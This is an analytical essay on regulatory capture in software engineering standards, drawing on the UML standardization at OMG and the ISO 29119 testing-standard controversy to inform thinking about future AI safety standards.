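# What software engineering standardization battles suggest about capture of AI safety standards

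## What technical standards are and what it means to capture one

A technical standard is a published document of requirements or guidance that many parties agree to use, whether or not any law requires it. Standards fix the thickness of bank cards, the width of car tyres and the dimensions of freight containers. They also cover work that can't be physically measured, such as how a company should plan, document and test its software. Engineers, consultants and large buyers have tried several times since the late 1980s to standardize software work, and standards bodies (organisations that issue standards) are now writing comparable documents for artificial intelligence. The companies that will have to follow a standard usually help to write it. This may be sensible, because they know the technology, but it may also let them skew the standard in their own favour, which scholars of regulation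 call capture.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, define a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. HZN's *Standard*, a glossary entry from Croatia's national standards institute, reproduces this definition, along with a note that standards should aim at "the promotion of optimum community benefits". Academic definitions put more weight on the problem that a standard solves. Grillo, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization*, reviewed 1,313 papers and defined standardization as recording a limited set of solutions to coordination problems, in the expectation that many parties will use them repeatedly.

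Product standards specify the design or performance of a finished product, while process standards specify how people organise and document the work behind it. Wijen (2014) notes in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that environmental labels include both types. The ISO 14000 family covers improvements in a company's processes, while the Marine Stewardship Council's fish label sets absolute performance requirements. Compliance with a product standard tells a buyer more about whether the product works. A fire crew finds out in seconds whether a hose fits a hydrant, but a customer who knows that a software supplier held all its design reviews still does not know whether the software works.

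Standards arise by three main routes. In formal bodies such as ISO and the IEC, national delegations negotiate and vote. These two organisations account for about 80 percent of all international product standards, according to *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010), and a World Trade Organization agreement obliges member states to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible. In industry consortia, companies join directly and no country has a seat. The most important consortium for software engineering is the Object Management Group (OMG), made up of computer companies and users. A product can also become a standard through market dominance, as Microsoft Windows did when enough people bought it that other companies had to build for it. Büthe and Mattli also describe government agencies that write a specification and impose it on suppliers, and one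 of the software cases resembles this.

In *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), ISO accepts that private standards may be valid for their purpose but holds that they do not follow the disciplines of formal international standards. ISO competes with the private bodies, which is a reason to discount its opinion somewhat.

### Five steps in a standard's life

Every standard that comes to matter is drafted, agreed on, required, checked and revised, and an interested party can gain something different at each step.

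Drafting a standard offers the plainest advantage. If the text matches what a company already makes, that company avoids the cost of redesign, which falls on its rivals instead. In 1986 a Japanese product safety association adopted a standard for skis at the request of the country's young ski industry. Büthe and Mattli report that no foreign manufacturer met the design specifications for the safety seal, and that the official reason was that Japanese snow was "different". The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) wrote more generally in *Institutionalized Organizations* that powerful organisations try to build their own goals and procedures into society's rules, so that competitors must fight both in the market and under rules that suit the established firm. An incumbent is an established firm whose present products, methods or services a standard can protect or threaten.

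Next the participants have to agree. Standards bodies work by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest, but doesn't require unanimity. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which interests count as important and who attends. The definition that ISO (1976) once used was broad, referring to "consensus or general approval of all interests affected". But Büthe and Mattli find that in practice the participants are mainly the firms that make a product and the firms that buy it as a component, while non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented. A company that can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years has an influence that a consumer group or a freelance programmer can rarely match, even when the meetings are open to everyone.

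A standard is voluntary until someone with power over others requires it, as when a legislature writes it into law or a large buyer refuses to order products that don't meet it. European law has a softer mechanism, the presumption of conformity, under which following certain standards counts as meeting the legal requirements they cover. A requirement guarantees demand for products that already comply and for advice on how to comply. It can also reduce competition, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small firm as for a large one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a summary of an essay by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives two American examples. Large drug companies bear the cost of proving that new drugs are safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to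 exit. Peltzman allows that such rules may still do more good than harm, so a heavier burden on small firms is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

Once a standard exists, someone has to check whether products and organisations meet it. Conformity assessment is the general name for any procedure that does this, from a company's own declaration to an outside audit. Certification is narrower and means a written statement by an outside assessor. Assessors, trainers and consultants make their living from these checks, and they do better when requirements are elaborate and checks are frequent. The company being assessed would usually prefer a lenient check, and it has some ability to get one where it picks and pays its own assessor. The buyer may not object, though one might expect it to. Meyer and Rowan argue that outside parties often don't want close inspection, and that accrediting agencies,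 boards of trustees and government departments take credentials at face value because this is more stable and certain than relying on real inspection.

Companies also have an interest in whether a standard is revised, which is easy to overlook. A company that has already paid to comply may want the old text to stay, since newcomers must still meet the cost. A firm that sells training may want a new edition every few years. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, discuss a case of the first kind, the American workplace standard for cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi had noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they complied, and presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to entry. Carpenter and Moss think he concluded this too quickly, because inertia, the difficulty of changing any American rule, or public support for the standard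 would have produced the same silence. Long-lived standards are common in any case. For example, ISO began reviewing the vocabulary in ISO/IEC (2004) in August 2024 and confirmed the 2004 edition in February 2026.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The modern argument about capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

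Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. His example was American oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry, except that existing refiners would have had to split it with every new entrant. Technical rules can serve the same ends. Stigler mentions building trade unions that used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials.

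Stigler's most detailed test concerned limits on the weight of trucks, which every American state had imposed by the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly on short hauls, so if railways had influenced the rules, the limits should have been tightest in states where the average rail journey was short. Stigler regressed the limits on that average, on the number of trucks on farms (farmers wanted heavy trucks) and on the share of roads with a high-quality surface. Limits were higher where each of these was higher, and together the three explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway. The regression is weaker evidence of capture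 than these two states' rules, because good roads can bear heavier trucks and a regulator with only the public in mind would also have produced part of the pattern.

This is roughly where Carpenter and Moss attack. Stigler held that one should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. But nearly every policy makes someone better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss therefore define capture more narrowly, as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should supply three things:

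- a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the rule ought to achieve that is specific enough to be proved wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither motive nor benefit is enough by itself to establish capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict test may lead them to miss real cases. The closest they know to a full demonstration is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American agency that, by Stigler's account, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they think the industry's role is hard to prove.

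Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees and directions of capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. Industries may seek more regulation or less. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms make a rule less strict or less costly than would best serve the public. A standards committee can be captured in either direction. An incumbent may push for demanding paperwork that keeps small rivals out, or for vague wording that requires little of anyone.

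The test needs some adjustment before it fits standards. Companies sit on the committees by design, so evidence of industry action is easy to find and proves little. The beneficiary may be a consultant or certifier who sells compliance rather than a company that has to comply, but Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than the regulated industry can do the capturing. The public interest is harder to apply because "optimum community benefits" is too vague to test. A testable claim, such as "companies with a higher rating deliver software with fewer defects", gives an allegation of capture a firmer basis.

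### Expertise, coordination and rents

Industry influence has two innocent explanations, and both are often correct. The people who build a product know things about it that no official or campaigner does, and agreeing on a standard is valuable in itself, sometimes more than the standard's content. When fire destroyed much of historic Baltimore, fire companies came from as far as New York but, Büthe and Mattli recount, mostly had to stand idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Almost any common coupling would have been better than none. If one manufacturer's coupling had become the national standard, the manufacturer would have profited and Baltimore would have benefited too. Suspicion is more justified when a cheaper or more open alternative would serve users as well as a requirement does, and the requirement's sponsors knew this but pressed for it anyway.

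Economists have a separate term, rent-seeking, for gaining income through rules or political influence without producing anything of matching value. Paying lobbyists to obtain a restriction on rivals may be a rational investment for a firm, but the spending is part of the harm because it uses up real resources merely to move wealth from others to the firm, according to Econlib, an online economics reference. The economist Anne Krueger estimated that government regulation in India created rents equal to 7.3 percent of national income in 1964. Selling compliance is not rent-seeking in itself, since an auditor who finds dangerous faults earns the fee. But if the certificate does nothing except admit its holder to a tender, the auditor is collecting a rent and will have reason to defend the rule that makes tenders depend on certificates.

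### Decoupling

A standard can also fail without anyone steering it. Meyer and Rowan observed that many organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from daily work, which has to adapt to circumstances the rules don't cover. They called this decoupling. Hospitals count treatments and try to ignore cure rates. In an example that bears directly on software, a large defence contractor may be paid for following agreed procedures "even if the product is ineffective". Meyer and Rowan did not regard all this as fraud, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations perform worse overall.

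Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what an organisation has adopted on paper and what its people do. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the procedure faithfully, but it does not achieve its intended result. Bromley and Powell think the second kind is more prevalent and consequential, and associate it with increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform and resources diverted from the organisation's core goals. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, give auditing as an example. Organisations do carry out the audits, and set up committees and appoint officers to manage them, yet all this may be only loosely connected to the organisation's purpose.

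An inspector can catch a gap between policy and practice by visiting, but visits won't reveal means–ends decoupling, because everyone is doing what the document requires. Wijen argues that where causes and results are hard to observe, stricter compliance can move an organisation further from the standard's goal. To stop adopters from cheating, standard-setters make the rules concrete and uniform and attach strong incentives to them. Such rigid rules are poorly suited to varied local conditions and leave adopters little room for judgment. Wijen's argument is conceptual and draws on sustainability standards, but software development is similarly opaque.

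### The four software cases

UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is a notation for drawing software designs. The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) and its successor CMMI rate an organisation's software development process from 1 to 5. ISO's standards cover quality management, the software life cycle and software testing. Essence, developed by a group called SEMAT (Software Engineering Method and Theory), is a common vocabulary for describing development methods.

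| Case | Date | Standards body | Who drafted | Who had to comply | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UML | 1997 | OMG | Rational Software, a tool vendor, with partner companies | Nobody by law; in practice, tool makers who wanted compatible products | Mostly the tool makers themselves |
| CMM and CMMI | 1991 and 2000 | Software Engineering Institute, a research centre with US defence funding | The institute's staff, with people from industry and government | Contractors whose buyers, above all in US defence, asked for a rating | Appraisers with the institute's authorisation, often in the pay of the company under appraisal |
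| ISO process and testing standards | 1987 (ISO 9001), 1995 (ISO/IEC 12207), 2013 (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119) | ISO, with the IEC and the engineers' association IEEE for some texts | Committees of experts, mostly from national delegations | Suppliers whose customers or contracts asked for it | Outside certifiers for ISO 9001; usually the company itself for testing |
| Essence | 2014 | OMG | SEMAT's volunteers and supporting companies | Nobody | Nobody |

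## How tool vendors drafted UML

The best-known type of UML diagram is the class diagram, which uses boxes for the kinds of thing a program deals with and lines for the relations between them. Tratt, a computer scientist who worked on later versions of the standard, gives a small example in the memoir *UML*. A box labelled Employee lists a name and a salary. An arrow with a hollow triangular head runs to it from a box labelled Manager, which means that every manager is an employee and so also has a name and a salary. Another arrow between the boxes carries an asterisk, which means that a manager may manage any number of employees, including none. Other UML diagrams show the order in which parts of a program exchange messages, or the states that an object passes through.

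Some of UML's notation is convention, like the diameter of a hose coupling. Grady Booch, one of UML's three original authors, used to draw classes as puffy clouds, as the software designer Rebecca Wirfs-Brock recalls in *Object design and analysis methods before and after UML*. Rectangles are no better in principle, as long as everyone uses the same shape. Deciding which aspects of a design get a standard diagram is less arbitrary, and the companies that sold design tools and training had a stake in that decision.

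### From fifty methods to one draft

An object-oriented program consists of units that combine data with the operations on that data. As this way of programming spread, consultants and researchers published methods for designing such programs, each with its own diagrams and sequence of steps. Nearly fifty existed by 1995, according to OMG (2012). Software companies sold computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools for drawing the diagrams, but customers could not move a design from one company's tool to another's. While UML was going through OMG, the journalist Bingley observed that the loudest advocates of a method were often the people selling the book about it.

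OMG had looked at the problem earlier in the decade and backed away. Its chairman, Richard Soley, told Melewski (2001) that OMG published a comparison of the methods and "took a lot of flak" for it. Melewski wrote the article, *UML*, shortly before the standard was adopted.

In October 1994, James Rumbaugh left General Electric for Rational Software, a tool vendor whose chief scientist was Booch. The two men, who were among the best-selling method authors, began to merge their methods. Martin Fowler, an independent consultant who wrote an early book on UML, told Bingley that Rational at one point talked of standardizing "the Microsoft way", and that some rivals formed an "Anti-Booch Coalition". In Fowler's view, OMG revived its methods group because it did not want Rational to set the standard without outside influence.

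Soley instead credited Ivar Jacobson, a third well-known author, with pushing for a new effort. Harvey Mudd College's *History of UML* dates that push to early 1995 and says that at a meeting that June, the leading methodologists or their representatives agreed to seek a standard through OMG. The two accounts are compatible. Jacobson did not stay independent for long. At a conference in October 1995, Rational revealed that it was buying his company, Objectory. At the same event, Booch and Rumbaugh presented a first draft of their "Unified Method", numbered 0.8 to signal that it was unfinished.

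During 1996 the three men changed "method" to "language". A method tells designers what to do and in what order, while a modelling language only supplies the diagrams and their meanings. Asked why Rational had chosen a less ambitious goal, its marketing director, Adam Frankl, told Bingley that the new one was "a solvable problem". The narrower scope made agreement easier because other companies could keep their own procedures. It also left Rational free to sell a procedure of its own, the Rational Unified Process, which used UML as its notation and, by Wirfs-Brock's account, became the leading object-oriented development process.

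Rational also recruited partners with their own interests. Microsoft wanted UML to support DCOM, its technology for connecting software components. Oracle wanted UML to fit well with its products, and Hewlett-Packard meant to adapt its Fusion method. About 1,000 comments came in, but Frankl said that Booch, Rumbaugh and Jacobson had basically worked out the text themselves.

### What OMG asked for and what it adopted

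OMG's members, about 700 companies in 1996, fund and run the consortium. OMG does not write its own specifications, and Essence, which it issued later, also came from outside. A task force publishes a request for proposals, teams of members submit drafts, and the task force comments on the drafts and encourages the teams to merge them. A majority of the task force must then recommend a final proposal, which OMG's Architecture Board and a larger technology committee must approve. A company that arrives with a finished draft has a head start under this procedure, and the same may be true where companies supply drafts of AI standards.

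OMG's original aim was mainly to make tools work together. When OMG revived its methods group in 1995, Tech Monitor reported that the goal was a common metamodel, a formal definition of the elements a design may contain and how they can be connected. With a shared metamodel, one tool can in principle read another's files even if the two draw the same element differently. OMG's *Analysis and Design Platform Task Force Charter* (January 1996) lists interoperable tools, reusable designs and "common semantics, metamodel, and abstract syntax". The charter does not mention notation, the visible shapes and lines.

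But the request for proposals that followed in June 1996 did include notation. In *Object-Oriented Modelling Languages*, a contemporary review of the submissions, Frank thought that OMG was still primarily interested in tools, but he quotes a requirement for notations that let people exchange diagrams "without semantic loss". He objected that tools and people need different specifications. A tool has to store information about versions and users, for example, whereas a language for people has to suit human perception. OMG had widened its own request, so Rational did not slip a notation past a committee that had asked only for a file format. A draft of UML was already in circulation by then.

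Six teams, representing nineteen companies by OMG's count, answered in January 1997. Softeam's submission ran to 37 pages, that of IBM and ObjecTime to 196, and that of Rational and eight partners to more than 550. The clearest sign of Rational's advantage, though, is how its rivals treated UML:

- Softeam mainly suggested alternatives to a few UML concepts.
- Taskon and two partners offered an extension to UML and to a competing language.
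- IBM and ObjecTime left notation out entirely and mentioned UML as a possible application of their framework.
- Platinum Technology had formed an alliance of 28 members in response to Rational's proposal, but Tech Monitor reported that its version would support UML too.

In effect, several of the competing teams were already writing comments on Rational's text.

The teams then negotiated for most of 1997. Steve Cook, who led IBM's side, gives the fullest account of what it won and lost in *Designing precise and flexible graphical modelling languages for software development* (Cook, 2017). The standard included all of IBM's constraint language, which states rules that a diagram can't show, but left out its mechanism for building specialised languages on a small common core. Cook calls the resulting single language "in effect a political compromise". Frankl confirmed the exchange from Rational's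 side, telling Bingley that IBM agreed to back UML once Rational had adopted parts of IBM's proposal.

Platinum got less of what it wanted. It had pressed for a standard way to move data between tools, but one of its managers told Melewski that the company had to put this "on hold" for lack of time. On 25 September 1997 the task force recommended UML unanimously, and OMG adopted it in November. By then the rival teams had all joined the UML submission, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of opinion outside the task force. A month after adoption, OMG (1997) published a new request for a format that would let tools exchange models.

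Notation had therefore taken priority over making tools work together, although only the second was among the charter's stated aims. Mary Loomis of Hewlett-Packard, who co-chaired the task force, gave a reasonable technical explanation. She said that everyone had been using different terms and notations, and that the group had to settle these before it could define a detailed metamodel. The delay still suited vendors whose customers could have left more easily if they could take their designs with them. The exchange format OMG eventually adopted supposedly never worked very well, according to Computer Things' *Why UML "Really" Died* (2021), which draws on its author's memory of interviews with people involved. Cook reports that a later OMG working group traced part of the trouble to ambiguity in UML itself.

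### Who could take part

Companies could join OMG, but taking part required staff time and travel. Tratt recalls that by the early 2000s OMG met in person five times a year. John Artim, a user-interface architect at a container shipping company, raised the problem on a conference panel in October 1997, between the task force's vote and final adoption. In the panel report by Coleman, Ohnjec and colleagues (1997), Artim wrote that participation was "resource intensive", so it tended to exclude many practitioners. Members of one workshop on interface design had been relying on a single participant, whose employer happened to be an OMG reviewer, to pass on their comments. Artim wanted non-members to be able to submit technical reviews, though he accepted that this would mean more comments to read.

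Wirfs-Brock, who sat on the same panel, recounts in *Did Standardization Kill Software Modeling Innovation?* (2025) that voting members tended to be consultancies or tool vendors with a commercial interest in the outcome. Her own case shows that belonging to OMG did not guarantee that UML would accommodate a member's method. Her employer, ParcPlace-Digitalk, was a member but saw itself as a programming-tools business and was unwilling to take an active part in shaping UML. Her method, responsibility-driven design, starts from what each object in a program is responsible for and which others it works with. UML had no good place for much of this. Wirfs-Brock says that techniques outside the standard were first discounted, then ignored, "and eventually forgotten".

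Wirfs-Brock had her own method to defend, and her account is a recollection, not a count of what designers used before and after UML. Her method also survived, and she published another book on it in 2003 that included UML diagrams. She answers no to the question in her title. She thinks that developers have since divided into those who buy brand-name methods and those who go straight to code, and that there is still room for new ideas.

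UML's best-organised opponents, a group of researchers and consultants called OPEN, never answered OMG's request, which Bingley thought a missed opportunity. The group produced a full method and a rival modelling language, arguing that UML's roots in data modelling made it unsuitable for objects. It was not simply shut out, since Henderson-Sellers and Graham's *OPEN the Door to the Future* lists among the contributors Bran Selic, who became a lead author of the IBM and ObjecTime submission, and Jim Odell, later a co-chair of OMG's task force on analysis and design.

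Some objections came from UML's supporters. In *Evaluation of the Unified Modeling Language*, Bock, Murphy and Justice (1997) said they favoured UML but reported "serious flaws" in version 1.0. Smaller tool vendors complained about scope and cost. Mark McGregor of Popkin told Bingley that his company would support UML "because we have to", as the market would demand it. He worried that the language would grow until nobody wanted to read the books. Michael Jannery of Cayenne Software, which supported five diagram types, told Melewski that no vendor could realistically implement all of version 1.1.

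### The case for a common language

Rumbaugh replied on the panel that UML could end "petty wars" over small differences in notation. He argued that vendors could build better tools if they did not have to guess which of dozens of notations would survive, and that customers could choose a tool on its merits. OMG's *UML History FAQ* similarly argues that the older languages had much the same expressive power and that quarrels over them put off new users.

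Rational and OMG had reasons to say this, but customers said it too. A chief scientist at MCI Systemhouse, a systems integrator and Rational partner, told Melewski that agreeing on terms had brought "significant economies" because projects had spent so much time learning a common method. A manager at Southwestern Bell, which was not a submitter, had waited for UML so that his team would not have to switch later. The team also bought Rational's design tool, Rational Rose, at about $3,600 a copy. Even Artim recommended UML to his own company. Wirfs-Brock had always drawn objects as circles and found UML's squares alien, but she said on the panel that she would give up her conventions to be understood without translation.

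The rivals who joined did so voluntarily, although refusing became harder as others signed up. McGregor's remark is what one would expect from a vendor who disliked a standard but could not risk being the only one without it. Coordination standards normally create this pressure, and a better notation would have done so too. The Register (2005) went further, arguing that UML's fixed set of diagrams in effect imposed a method on all suppliers. It also raised the possibility that Rational had intended this from the start, but offered no evidence of intent.

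### UML 2 and the cost of changing a standard

After OMG adopted UML, its drafters kept much of their influence. OMG said that the original submitters would take part in revisions, and most members of the first revision group had worked on the final submission. They knew the text and its faults better than anyone else, and they also had products that depended on it.

OMG requested proposals for a major revision of UML in 2000. Cook wanted UML to become a family of smaller languages and persuaded IBM to fund a feasibility study, but he says the study had little effect because "vested interests were too powerful". He moved to Microsoft in 2003, partly out of frustration. He called the version that OMG published in 2005 "an architectural mess", and even version 2.4 defined one basic element in seven places. Version 2.5 removed the duplicates in 2015, after a clean-up whose report ran to 1,115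 pages, longer than the specification. Cook is not a neutral source, since his preferred design had been rejected twice and he helped lead the clean-up, but the repeated definitions are documented.

In the same meetings, Tratt also saw that some tool vendors, often small ones, wanted to spend as little as possible on updating their software and sometimes delayed changes by letting the time run out. This complicates the usual picture of capture by the largest firm. Computer Things blames IBM, repeating a claim that after IBM bought Rational in 2003, it blocked any change incompatible with Rational's older tools. Its author calls the claim gossip, and IBM had been paying for reform before the purchase.

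Tratt also describes failures that can be explained without commercial motives. In a room of 20 people arguing over definitions, perhaps one or two could turn the result into a precise specification. Worse, the group was trying to standardize things that did not yet exist. OMG had begun to promote the automatic generation of programs from UML models, even though its own rules required specifications to be based on well-understood technology. When Tratt evaluated the most ambitious tool of this kind, it produced code full of gaps that he had to fill by hand, and any change to the model stopped about half of his additions from working. OMG and the tool vendors stood to gain if the idea succeeded, which may help explain why doubts got so little attention, but Tratt puts more weight on the group having talked itself into optimism.

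### Whether developers used it, and whether it helped

For *UML in Practice*, Petre (2013) interviewed 50 professional developers at 50 companies, mostly in Europe and North America. Thirty-five did not use UML at all. Eleven used parts of it informally for as long as it helped, and three used it to generate code once a design had settled. One drew the diagrams afterwards to satisfy managers or customers, a small example of the gap between policy and practice that Bromley and Powell describe. None worked in a company that had adopted UML wholeheartedly. Several said that UML was needlessly complex, or that it left out too much of the system around the software. Others had tried it on a project or two and found that it added nothing to what they already did.

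Petre found the interviewees through personal contacts and mailing lists, so the proportions cannot be generalized to all developers, and she thinks the sample may lean towards people with something to say about UML. Other surveys she reviews found more use. In a 2007 survey of 113 practitioners, 52 percent used UML, compared with about a third of 226 developers in a 2002 survey. Part of the difference may come from what counts as use. One of Petre's interviewees attended a workshop where about 47 of 50 people raised their hands when a speaker from IBM asked who used UML. The speaker took this to mean that they had adopted it fully and rigorously, but the interviewee guessed that about 45 of them only occasionally borrowed from it, as he did.

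UML may still help those who use it, even if few people do. Two sets of controlled experiments tested whether UML documents help people modify an existing program. In *The Impact of UML Documentation on Software Maintenance*, Arisholm, Briand and colleagues (2006) gave UML documents to some students at two sites and not to others. On complex tasks, once the students had got used to the documents, those with UML made more correct changes and designed them better. They did not save time, and on simple tasks the work of updating the diagrams could outweigh the benefit.

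Dzidek, Arisholm and Briand (2008) followed this with a study of 20 professional developers, who worked on a real system over a longer period. In *A Realistic Empirical Evaluation of the Costs and Benefits of UML in Software Maintenance*, they report that the group with UML made changes whose functional correctness was 54 percent higher on average (p = 0.03). Design quality was 7 percent higher and the work took 14 percent longer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

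This is fairly good evidence that accurate diagrams can help with maintenance, though 20 people is a small sample. It is much weaker evidence for the standard, because the experiments compared having UML documents with not having them, and diagrams in an older notation might have worked just as well. The experiments also did not test the larger UML 2 programme of generating software from models. Petre cites a review of 49 papers on UML published up to 2008, which found that most were laboratory studies, often with students, and that only two dealt with adoption.

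### How far this was capture

Carpenter and Moss's test starts with a claim about the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong. OMG's charter provides one, which is that customers should be able to move designs between tools. UML 1 did not make this possible, and the task force knowingly left the exchange format for later. But users also wanted a common notation, and they got one within about 18 months of the request. UML 1 moved away from one public purpose while serving another, which falls far short of showing that the public would have been better off without it.

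What the vendors did is easy to document. Rational hired one leading author, bought another's company and wrote most of the first draft. Its partners asked for features that suited their products. Wirfs-Brock thinks tool vendors, especially Rational, wanted the industry to settle on a way of working that suited their own tools. That is plausible, but Rational also agreed to hand the UML trademark to OMG and accepted changes from competitors. A company trying to expand the market for all vendors' tools, including its own, would have acted in much the same way.

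The allegation is stronger for UML 2, where two insiders independently describe vendors resisting changes that might have improved the standard. But overambition and a shortage of expertise also explain much of the failure, and neither memoir shows which firm blocked which improvement. If UML was captured at all, the capture was weak, since the standard still did some good. The harm was also limited because no law required UML and few buyers insisted on it. Tool vendors largely had to support it, but most developers could ignore it, and many did.

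## How ISO declared consensus over testers' objections

Unlike OMG, where companies vote, ISO gives votes to countries, each represented by one national standards body, such as BSI in Britain. A company or tester who wants to influence an ISO standard normally has to go through that body. This should make it harder for a single vendor to dominate, but it doesn't settle whose views a country's vote reflects. In 2014 a group of well-known software testers accused ISO of declaring agreement on a testing standard that many in their profession rejected.

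ISO already had a family of process standards for software. ISO 9000-3 explained how to apply ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, to software companies, and TickIT, a scheme backed by British government and industry, certified companies on that basis. ISO/IEC 12207 (1995) sets out the processes in a software system's life, from purchase or development to maintenance. ISO/IEC 15504, often called SPICE, is a method for rating such processes, and a newer series began to replace it in 2015. These documents did not suit very small firms, so ISO and the IEC wrote ISO/IEC 29110 for organisations of up to 25 people. A certificate or a high rating does not necessarily mean better software.

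### How a draft becomes an ISO standard

National bodies that take an active part in a committee are its participating members, or P-members. They appoint experts to a working group, which writes the draft. Under the current directives from ISO/IEC (2026), these experts act in a personal capacity, so a Danish expert need not speak for Danish testers or even for the Danish standards body. The parent committee appoints the group's chair, called the convenor, for terms of up to three years, with no limit on reappointment. The convenor may invite an outsider to at most two meetings, and anyone who wants to attend more needs a formal appointment.

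The working group operates by consensus, so someone has to decide whose sustained opposition is important enough to count, and whether to count people who oppose having any standard.

Once the committee agrees on the technical content, the draft goes to all ISO members, who have 12 weeks to vote. In the guide *My ISO job*, ISO (2020) gives two conditions for approval: two thirds of the committee's P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. An approved draft goes straight to publication unless the committee's leaders add a final ballot. (European standards bodies have since allowed a similar shortcut for some AI standards.)

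Suppose 25 P-members and 10 other national bodies take part in a ballot. Among the P-members, 16 vote yes, 4 vote no and 5 abstain. Abstentions don't count, so 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, are in favour. Among the other bodies, 8 vote yes and 2 vote no. That makes 6 negative votes out of 30, or 20 percent, and the draft passes both tests.

Suppose that each of the 30 national bodies took its position from a majority vote in a panel of ten testers, and that the panels split 6 to 4 in the 24 countries that voted yes and were unanimously opposed in the 6 that voted no. Then 24 × 4 + 6 × 10 = 156 of the 300 testers opposed the draft, which is a majority. Real panels usually look for consensus too, and an evenly divided one might abstain, but abstentions don't count against a draft. Testers outside the panels have no vote, so a petition with thousands of names would not change the result. The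 draft would fail if two more national bodies switched to no.

National bodies also differ in how closely they read the drafts they vote on. ACCU, an association of programmers, described a culture of approving by default in fast-track ballots, where an outside organisation submits a finished text. The testing standard was not fast-tracked. Approval is not automatic even in fast-track ballots, and ACCU's *Life in the Fast Lane* reports on a draft that the national bodies voted down.

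### The testing standard and its opponents

Work on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series of standards for software testing, began in 2007. ISO had no group with much testing experience, so it created Working Group 26, with the British consultant Stuart Reid as convenor. As with UML, the drafters built on existing work. The new series was to replace two standards from the engineers' association IEEE and two British ones. According to BCS (2018), the British computing society, several of the group's standards were largely based on the British texts, which a BCS working party had developed. The working party dated from 1989 and, by its own account, led the ISO group.

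ISO published the first three parts of the series in 2013, covering concepts, test processes and test documentation. The third part has templates for documents including a test policy, a test plan, test case specifications, reports on whether the test data and equipment are ready, logs of test runs and fault reports. InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* quotes the series' promoters describing it as "the only internationally-recognised and agreed standards for software testing".

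Not everyone with a professional interest had heard of the draft standard. In *International Software Testing Standard*, a July 2013 message to a mailing list on system safety, Inge (2013), an engineer at the British defence ministry, said he had come across an overview of the draft "by chance". He asked whether anyone had experience with the drafts or thought they would help with safety-critical software. This is a single anecdote, but a working group should want comments from engineers like him before publication.

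Most of the later opposition came from the context-driven school, a movement of testers who hold that good testing depends on the project and on the skill of the person exploring the software. In August 2014, James Christie, a testing consultant and former auditor, gave a talk called "Standards: Promoting Quality or Restricting Competition?" at one of the movement's conferences. It introduced many of the testers there to the idea of rent-seeking. Within days, the International Society for Software Testing started a petition to stop the standard.

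The consultant Michael Bolton signed the petition, and on his site DevelopSense he invited others to help it reach 1,000 names, a target he called arbitrary. He did not expect ISO to give way. In *Frequently-Asked Questions About the 29119 Controversy*, he explained that the signatories wanted a record of opposition. If a lawyer or auditor later asked why a tester had not followed the internationally agreed standard, the tester could use that record to show that the agreement was not real.

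### Whose agreement counted

*How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)* (Bach, 2014) is the best-known statement of the complaint. James Bach, one of the context-driven school's most prominent members, recalled a management class in which his group grew tired of arguing with him and declared consensus over his objections. He thought ISO had done the same to his school. He argued that the working group could not claim to be unaware of the school's views, because the school had two organisations and several large conferences, and he had debated Reid on stage more than once. In a comment under the post, Christie added that ISO's position was circular if only people who already wanted such a standard counted towards consensus on it.

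Andrew Banks, who sat on the British panel that follows the working group's activities, replied to the critics in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*. He suggested that they would achieve more by working constructively through their own national bodies. Bach gives no example of a national body turning away a context-driven tester. Bach also wrote that his school would never have agreed to a standard built on templates, and that the craft would not be ready for one for years. If such opposition could prevent consensus, any organised school of thought could veto a standard in its field.

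Bach's numbers don't settle whether his school was an important part of the profession. He mentions tens of thousands of testers who had watched his lectures or bought his books, but not all of them will have opposed the standard. Still, the school was large and visible enough to make "internationally agreed" a misleading description of the profession's opinion. Showing that ISO broke its own rules is harder, because its ballots measure agreement among national bodies.

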